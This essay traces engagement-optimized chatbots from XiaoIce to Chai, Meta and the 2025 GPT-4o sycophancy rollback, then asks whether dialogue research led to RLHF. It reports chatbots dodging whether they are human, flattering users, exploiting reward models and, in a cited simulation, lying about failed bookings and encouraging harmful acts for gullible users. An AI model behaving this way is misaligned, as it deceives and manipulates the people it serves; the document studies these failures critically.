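XiaoIce's makers gave it the persona of an 18-year-old girl (19 according to Shum and colleagues) who was reliable, affectionate and funny. To choose the persona, they analyzed conversations between millions of people and labeled users "desired" if they did not swear, bully others or make inappropriate requests. Most of these users were young women, so the makers designed XiaoIce to resemble one.

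Li Di, the head of the XiaoIce team, said in Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* that 75 percent of XiaoIce's Chinese users were male and that most came from small towns and villages. Many regarded it as a girlfriend. It flirted with users and exchanged sexual messages with some, although its makers had chosen the persona partly to avoid inappropriate talk.

Zhou and colleagues wrote that a chatbot should never leave users confused about whether they are talking to a machine. In a sample conversation from the same paper, however, a new user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies that he will find out if he chats with it more. When he then asks whether it is an AI chatbot, it answers, "So what?" The first reply encourages him to keep talking but doesn't meet the makers' own standard of honesty.

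### Comfort and dependence

Li Di defended XiaoIce as a comfort to people whom others neglected, and said that it would not exist in a perfect society. Some users' accounts support him. One man told Sixth Tone that a message from XiaoIce had stopped him from killing himself. In *‘Always there’*, Laurie Chen (2021) interviewed a woman in Beijing who had turned to a virtual boyfriend from XiaoIce after a painful breakup. The woman said that telling it her troubles relieved the pressure, and that she considered therapy expensive and not always effective.

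These accounts show that XiaoIce could help people, but not how often it did. Journalists found users who were still attached to it, and nobody had randomly assigned lonely people to use XiaoIce or go without it. The A/B tests had hundreds of thousands of users or more to draw on, so the makers could have surveyed both groups about loneliness or sleep, but the outcomes they reported were the numbers of conversation turns and users.

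Chen Jing, who studies digital culture at Nanjing University, told Sixth Tone that chatbots like XiaoIce could draw vulnerable people into a form of addiction and leave them open to exploitation. She also said the company has an interest in longer conversations because they supply data it can use in other products. One user with brittle bone disease started talking to XiaoIce at 16, often night after night. Once, when he stayed away, it sent a message saying it was very worried and asking him to write when he was free. A worried friend or a company trying to win back a lapsed customer might send the same message.

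Zhou and colleagues, who built XiaoIce, warned that its "perfect" personality might give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They wrote that XiaoIce could never replace human company and should help users connect with other people. They also asked whether users should stay in control if they were harming themselves by talking only to XiaoIce, and answered that the system could step in. Li Di said that XiaoIce watched for signs of depression and sent supportive messages after a breakup. He said its virtual partners were meant as a "rebound" for people still looking for a human partner.

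These aims conflict with CPS. If XiaoIce helped a lonely man make friends, he would probably talk to it less, and his shorter sessions would count against the version that had helped him. A measure that fitted the stated aims would have to credit XiaoIce for at least some of the users who no longer needed it.

Long conversations also had a commercial use. Rinna, the Japanese version, could work out that a user was hungry, keep chatting until it was clear what they wanted, and then send a coupon from a grocery store. Zhou and colleagues reported that more people acted on these offers than on ordinary coupons or advertisements.

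### After Microsoft

In July 2020 Microsoft announced that it would turn XiaoIce into an independent company. GeekWire reported that Harry Shum, the former head of Microsoft's AI research and a co-author of both papers, would be its chairman and Li Di its chief executive. Microsoft kept a stake and said the move would speed up local innovation. Caixin reported in *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) that the stake was small and that the plan included cutting the staff by two thirds.

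The social app QQ removed XiaoIce in 2017 and later reinstated it, and WeChat removed it in 2019. The chatbot had held political and sexual conversations that Chinese regulators found unacceptable, and had once told a user that its Chinese dream was to move to the United States. Its makers added a large filter, which Li Di admitted made it "dumber". Some fans felt betrayed, and one complained that the company had used them as tools to make XiaoIce smart and was now taking it away. The strictest limits on the chatbot therefore came from regulators and social apps, and its makers accepted them even though they hurt its most engaged users.

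The new company let people choose the name, appearance and personality of a virtual partner, and sold financial analysis and virtual assistants to other businesses. It raised hundreds of millions of yuan from investors in November 2020. Chen (2021) reported that XiaoIce had 150 million users in China and accounted for 60 percent of the world's conversations between people and AI. In 2023 the company was promoting Xiaoice Island, a social app that appears in China Daily's *Top 10 Chinese AIGC enterprises* (2023).

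By then, large language models had removed XiaoIce's technical lead, since one model could write fluent replies without databases of old conversations or hundreds of separate skills. Li Di was still chief executive in January 2024, when he told TMTPost that China's more than 100 large models would soon be hard to tell apart. Companionship remained popular on the newer systems. *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) reported that users mourned their custom personas online after Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, announced in 2026 that it would end them. One woman wrote a memorial to the "AI husband" she had talked to for two years.

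## Chai and GPT-4o: engagement and approval as rewards for language models

XiaoIce's makers used the average length of conversations to compare versions of their chatbot. In 2023 Chai Research reported using engagement to choose individual replies. In 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward for GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

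### How Chai chose its replies

Chai runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland.

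They then needed to know which replies people found engaging. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took most of their labels from what users did. The continuation label marked a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. With K = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation count as engaging and the last two do not. The retry label marked a reply as unengaging if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies.

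The continuation label marks the last replies in a conversation as failures, whether the user was bored or left for an unrelated reason, such as catching a bus. Unrelated departures matter little over millions of conversations, but some errors are systematic. A friendly "good night" nearly always comes at the end of a conversation, so a reward model fitted to these labels will probably score it low even when the user needs to sleep.

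The reward model, a version of the small language model GPT-2, used the recent conversation to predict the label for a possible reply. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and sent the one with the highest score.

The scores only select among GPT-J's replies and never change the model itself, so this is not reinforcement learning of the policy. Irvine and colleagues called it a first step towards such training. Picking the best of four replies can make any particular reply at most four times as likely. If GPT-J would produce a manipulative reply once in a million attempts, users would see it at most four times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training can make the same reply more likely again.

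### Longer conversations and returning users

In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers gave each group of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or none. The table shows changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
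| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. This is a problem for using conversation length, or XiaoIce's very similar CPS, as a measure of long-term engagement. A request for another reply is closer to a judgment of quality, which may be why avoiding such requests improved retention more.

These gains are relative. If a chatbot without a reward model retained 10 percent of new users after 30 days, the best version would have retained 13 percent.

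The version that raised retention by more than 30 percent lengthened conversations by only 17 percent, although the paper's abstract says that an increase of up to 70 percent in conversation length "translates to" that gain. The 70 percent may combine two other results. A reward model fitted to 12 million examples lengthened conversations by 51 percent, and choosing among 16 replies instead of four added another 14 percent but took four times as much computation.

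Star ratings were less useful as labels. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84 percent of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2 ± 2.5 percent), while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars raised it by about 10 percent. Ratings apparently helped the app more in avoiding bad replies than in finding excellent ones.

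Engagement also depends on things unrelated to what a chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter.

### Meta's character chatbots

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters. Its evidence that training can raise engagement is stronger than Chai's, because the researchers changed the model itself through reinforcement learning and tested eight versions on the public in week-long A/B tests.

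They measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is how regularly the average user was active during the week, and depth is how much people used the characters if they used them at all. Depth leaves out people who didn't use the characters, a weakness it shares with CPS, but breadth counts them as zeros. Seven of the eight versions improved both measures. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8 percent and depth by 11.2 percent. However, a one-week test can't distinguish lasting interest from novelty.

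Nie and colleagues wanted to increase engagement, but their reward came mainly from a model fitted to the judgments of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. This makes the method RLHF by the strict definition. They also fitted models that predicted users' behavior, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They used two of these models to help select example replies for training, but considered them too easy to exploit to serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favored flattery. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible.

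Even the annotator-based reward failed once. Before release, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from the public, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second comparison, on internal conversations, gave only 43.7 percent. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth hardly changed. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards they treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

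The reward model also went out of date quickly. One fitted to judgments collected up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats 61 percent of the time for its latest batch of data, but only 50 to 51 percent for the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič had suspected a similar problem when the weights in their PARADISE functions changed with the dialogue manager. Meta responded by continuing to collect judgments and refit the model.

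### Training on heart reactions

Another team at Meta did use predicted user approval as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta AI, the company's general assistant, partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples and combined its predictions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

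During training, Meta had the model generate four replies to each prompt and adjusted it towards the highest-scoring reply. Chai had also picked the best of four, but Meta trained the model on the chosen replies, so the changes could build up over about 10,000 steps. Han and colleagues then compared three versions of the model in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Predicted helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
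|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain amounts to about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it reflects the reactions of a tiny minority. The assistant also became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

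With the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes said goodbye to people who had shown no sign of leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often used a heart to close a conversation. Chai's continuation label has the opposite bias, because it would count a goodbye as a failure. Neither signal measures whether the user wanted to stop.

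*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined companion apps that answer a user's farewell with emotionally manipulative messages to prolong the chat.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who already like an assistant are likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users return.

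### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

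As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the reward based on votes gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If votes make up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.74. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.68. The two answers score the same at 30 percent, so two changes that are harmless separately can cross that point together.

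OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but neither account compares the model trained with and without the new reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes and how much, if any, from other sources. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from the models that supplied its training examples, even if the examples look neutral.

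OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch, and its other tests gave little warning of it. Evaluations on prepared questions generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and went ahead because of the response from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

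The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other measures, and the update had trained GPT-4o to get thumbs-up votes. Users were therefore likely to approve of its answers more often whether or not the answers had improved. Researchers had a similar problem when they tested dialogue policies on the same simulators they had used to train them.

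OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy, to block future launches over behavior problems even if A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using votes, though Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

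### An experiment with simulated votes

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of training on votes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied that effect in simulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models, which also voted on its replies. After each round, training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. (There was no separate reward model, so this was not RLHF in the strict sense.)

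| Situation | What tended to win approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | A report of success | Lie that the booking went through |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
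| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The simulated users rewarded bad behavior by design, so these results don't show how often real people would. In a further experiment using the conversations about temptation, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to give such advice to those users and to behave properly with the rest. It identified them from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent, although the researchers report that the effect did not require such explicit clues. A developer who looked only at average behavior could easily miss the harmful advice.

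The safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the encouragement of harmful behavior. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, but those tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

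Williams and colleagues picked situations where they expected problems, and they did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their experiment is good evidence that training will produce models that identify and exploit users who reward harmful replies, but it did not measure how many such users exist.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Several studies suggest that people prefer sycophantic replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI also made them less willing to repair their relationship with the other person in the conflict.

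Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk about personal matters with three unlabeled AIs: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which AI they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

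Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for later effects in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people, nor did their intellectual humility change. Their sense that the AI understood them grew over the three weeks. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, which would help only if people eventually tired of flattery.

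*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at feedback from actual use of Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that conversations with the potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Other results are less favorable to flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to be objective, two instructed to be sycophantic, and a baseline with no special instructions. Under repeated pressure to change its answers, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, and the more sycophantic version 8.7 percent. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions. In another, 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written.

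People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline, and their final emails were about equally good with all four. The groups had only about 50 people each, so the study could have missed small differences. The baseline also agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one test, which may have left little to gain from more agreement.

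In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants rated their trust in a balanced chatbot at 5.49 on average, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Some people dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed flattery and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks, and *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that an agreeable tone pleased some users and put off others.

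These findings are compatible if people dislike being contradicted more consistently than they like being praised. Affirmation has a clear advantage when people discuss personal troubles, but less of one when they discuss policy or want help with an email. A reward based on votes could therefore train a model to correct people less often, even where extra flattery would not increase its reward.

### Laws on companion chatbots

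An early version of California's bill SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. That rule would arguably have covered a reward model like Chai's, which is trained on whether people keep talking.

The governor approved the final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Creativity Machine's *Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”*. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, lists duties to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to have protocols against suicide and self-harm content, to report each year on crisis notifications, and to protect minors. It lists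 no rule against encouraging engagement. People harmed by a violation can sue, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could lead to large damage claims. New York has also enacted a law on companion chatbots.

China's regulator published draft rules in December 2025 in response to chatbots that offer emotional companionship and may be addictive, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the final rules cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction in a human-like way. The rules have been in force since July 15, 2026, and Article 10 sets a design requirement. Providers are liable for violations, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions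 takes force*. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

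## Whether dialogue research led to RLHF

Meta and OpenAI train chatbots with methods that dialogue researchers had tried in simpler forms years earlier, but that doesn't mean RLHF came from dialogue research. The researchers usually credited with RLHF worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of them took it up because they worried about the safety of advanced AI. They could have borrowed from dialogue research or reached similar ideas independently. Whether dialogue researchers would have developed RLHF for language models without them is a separate question.

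### The sources of the 2017 paper

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They used 900 choices, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a skill for which a reward function would be hard to write by hand.

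The design used by Christiano and colleagues has a lot in common with the system that Su and colleagues had tested on callers a year earlier. Both teams trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, asked people for judgments where the reward model was uncertain, and allowed for careless answers. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time.

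Even so, Christiano and his colleagues probably didn't borrow the design from Su and colleagues. They didn't cite that work, and Christiano's first post on the idea dates from 2015, before Su's experiment with callers was published. They credited their basic approach to papers by Riad Akrour and others on small control problems, and their way of asking for preferences to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. The formula that turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry.

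Their list of ten earlier works on learning from ratings or rankings includes one about dialogue, *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012). It calculated preferences between pairs of dialogues from ratings, instead of asking people to choose, and estimated a reward from those preferences. This is probably the 2012 experiment that Su and colleagues mentioned when they rejected comparisons as too expensive.

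*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016), also on the list, has a less obvious connection to dialogue research. Its co-writers included Romain Laroche, who had worked on the deployed telephone system that learned while in use, and Olivier Pietquin, who had built one of the goal-directed user simulators. Pietquin had since moved to DeepMind, and Christiano and colleagues thanked him for reading drafts of their paper, so someone who knew the dialogue research well had a chance to influence it. The acknowledgment doesn't include his suggestions, but the drafts and his comments on them could show what they were.

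*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey from outside the two companies, also describes the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep neural networks.

### What the language-model papers cite

Dialogue research is more visible in the papers that applied the method to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got much better summaries from larger models (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

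All three papers cite work by Jaques and colleagues, who trained chatbots on users' reactions, and two other dialogue papers from 2019. In one, Yi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Alexa Prize, learned a reward from human judgments and used it to improve a chatbot through supervised learning. In the other, Hancock and colleagues asked people what a chatbot should have said and trained it on their answers. Stiennon and colleagues also cite ACUTE-Eval, a method by Li, Weston and Roller in which people compare whole conversations.

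| Paper | Dialogue research cited | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Sugiyama and colleagues | Example of learning from ratings or rankings |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Jaques and colleagues | Drift penalty; example of human feedback as a reward |
| | Yi and colleagues; Hancock and colleagues | Examples of learning from human feedback |
| | Li, Miller and colleagues (film questions) | Support for collecting feedback in batches |
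| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Jaques and colleagues | Drift penalty; example of human feedback as a reward |
| | Yi and colleagues; Hancock and colleagues | Examples of human feedback as a reward |
| | Li, Weston and Roller | Support for comparisons instead of ratings |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Jaques, Yi, Hancock and their colleagues | Influences on earlier RLHF for text |

None of the four papers cites PARADISE, NJFun, Cobot, MILABOT or the reward model that Su and colleagues trained on live callers.

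The drift penalty is the only item in the table that became part of RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula as Jaques and colleagues but scaled it differently. The penalty was essential. When they removed it and rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment, the model wrote strings of words like "instantly easily easily easily".

But the penalty didn't originate in dialogue research. Ziegler and colleagues credited both the 2019 dialogue paper and a 2017 paper in which Jaques and others used the same idea to fine-tune a program that wrote music. The music paper is the more likely source, because OpenAI's team began fine-tuning language models in 2018 and the dialogue paper came out in mid-2019, only a few months before the team's own paper. Stiennon and colleagues cited only the dialogue paper for the penalty, so a reader who started there would overestimate dialogue research's contribution.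 The history of OpenAI's code would show when the team added the penalty.

Some of the other citations look like support that the researchers found afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues struggled to collect judgments continuously during training, decided that batches would be better, and then noted that Li, Miller and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. ACUTE-Eval came out in 2019, two years after Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores.

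Ouyang and colleagues say that work on dialogue and five other areas had "influenced" the earlier work on summaries. But Stiennon and colleagues had listed the same six areas, with the same papers, only as other areas that had used human feedback as a reward. Ouyang and colleagues' stronger wording in 2022 may therefore be a loose paraphrase. However, Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT team, had co-written a 2018 paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems. Ideas can spread through people like Lowe, or through an intermediate paper, without the original work appearing in a reference list.

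The direct influence of dialogue research on RLHF seems small. Stiennon and colleagues said their method for fitting a reward model came from work on search engines, where engineers had long used people's clicks to learn how to rank results.

### The case that RLHF was coming anyway

By the strict definition, dialogue researchers had already invented RLHF. ELVIS's small reward model dates from 1998, and Su and colleagues trained theirs on live callers in 2016. MILABOT's live tests began in July 2017, about a month after Christiano and colleagues published, so its design can hardly have depended on their paper. It remains uncertain whether anyone in the field would have trained a large language model this way.

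The main components of RLHF existed by 2016, though in separate systems. Researchers had learned rewards from people's ratings and collected feedback from live callers. Li and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot that wrote its own sentences, and they wanted to replace their reward formula with rewards from people. Work on user satisfaction also extended beyond booking systems. *Learning to control listening-oriented dialogue using partially observable markov decision processes* (2013) describes an agent meant to listen attentively, whose developers used satisfaction ratings to build its dialogue policy.

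By 2019, two dialogue projects had between them nearly everything that Ziegler and colleagues used except GPT-2. Yi and colleagues learned a reward for a chatbot's sentences but did not use reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues used reinforcement learning, users' votes and the drift penalty, but they used the votes directly as rewards or computed rewards from the text instead of fitting a reward model to people's judgments.

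Researchers in other areas of language technology were also approaching RLHF. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues learned rewards from human judgments of translations. In 2019, at about the same time as OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward model to ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained a summarizer to maximize it. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE, a standard automatic score based on overlapping words.

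This is fairly strong evidence that RLHF for text didn't depend on OpenAI, but all these projects came after June 2017, so the researchers could have taken the idea from Christiano and colleagues. The projects' reference lists and early plans would help settle this. If Böhm and colleagues were building on translation research, for instance, they would have invented it independently.

### The case that it was not

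In 2016, Li and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to train a dialogue model that generated replies word by word. Their work answers the objection that dialogue research could not have led to RLHF because its methods were designed to choose from very short lists, such as the 20 actions in Su and colleagues' system. Language models have far more possible outputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so even the 24-token passages in Ziegler's experiments have about 10^113 possible forms.

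Some dialogue research also used comparisons of free text. Asghar and colleagues had a person pick the best of a chatbot's five replies, although they didn't fit a reward model to the choices. Comparisons may not have been essential to RLHF, since Böhm and colleagues succeeded with ratings. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than scores for simulated robots, but neither was consistently better for Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up, partly because people's standards drifted as the model changed.

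Dialogue researchers could also get human labels. MILABOT's developers, a university team, collected 199,678 ratings of replies, about three times the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. Judging a summary takes longer, because the labeler has to read the original post, but the totals suggest that a determined dialogue group could have paid for enough feedback.

The lack of good language models was a much bigger obstacle. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype of RLHF for language using a recurrent network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Jaques and colleagues were still using recurrent networks in 2019, and people rated their models lower after reinforcement learning. RLHF for text took off only once researchers could start with a large pretrained transformer.

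The lack of pretrained transformers explains why dialogue researchers had no equivalent of InstructGPT in 2017, but not why they would have failed to produce one later. These models didn't come from safety research. Christiano later pointed out that ordinary language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, and that Radford's work on pretraining had nothing to do with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Dialogue groups would therefore have had such models even without safety research.

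XiaoIce's makers had huge numbers of conversations and judged their chatbot mainly by how long people kept talking. If a company with similar data and commercial incentives had been first to apply RLHF on a large scale, it might have fitted its reward model to user behavior, as Chai did for choosing replies. OpenAI instead paid trained labelers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Meta's character team later wanted engagement but still relied on annotators, because models of users' behavior were too easy to exploit. This suggests that companies might have ended up using paid annotators anyway, though Meta had OpenAI's example to follow.

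### Christiano's assessment and the replies

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF against critics who thought it had accelerated dangerous AI. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Su and colleagues had already trained a dialogue system with only a few hundred answers from callers, so these researchers may not have known about the dialogue work, or may have thought it too limited to matter.

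Christiano wanted to get RLHF working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. He thought that people would certainly have used RLHF sooner or later, and that his team had simply started before it was "a big deal commercially". He also thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

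Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to do it. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, and said that no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up RLHF in that time except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his point.

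Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had probably built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka thought this was a poor example because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued that RLHF would speed up commercialization. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organizations without close ties to Christiano. This is a good test, but it is hard to apply because DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger team on language models, later moved to DeepMind.

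The two also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was designed for conversation and easy to use, at a time when the public underestimated language models. He saw only a modest difference between OpenAI's earlier models text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. But other commenters noted that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so both models had learned from human judgments. The models might also have had different pretraining data.

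Habryka's counterexample was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He believed it had no RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. His information about its training came from another commenter's guesses. A different commenter blamed its behavior on poor supervised training, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did.

Ouyang and colleagues provide better evidence. Their labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 73 percent of the time. This counts against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts while the rankings covered 33,000. A decisive experiment would spend the same amount on each kind of data and test both models with real users.

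Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. He is right that the difference is a matter of degree. If dialogue researchers would have reached the same point in 2021, OpenAI's work saved a year or two, but if they would have needed until 2025, it mattered much more. Christiano also estimated that ChatGPT had hastened advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16. Both figures are guesses about the whole product, and RLHF would account for only part of its effect.

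### Invention and adoption

Much of this dispute is about adoption. A method can exist for years before companies use it widely. This happened with reinforcement learning in telephone systems, where developers preferred simpler designs even when those performed worse. Dialogue research could therefore have produced RLHF for text without making it a standard part of AI products.

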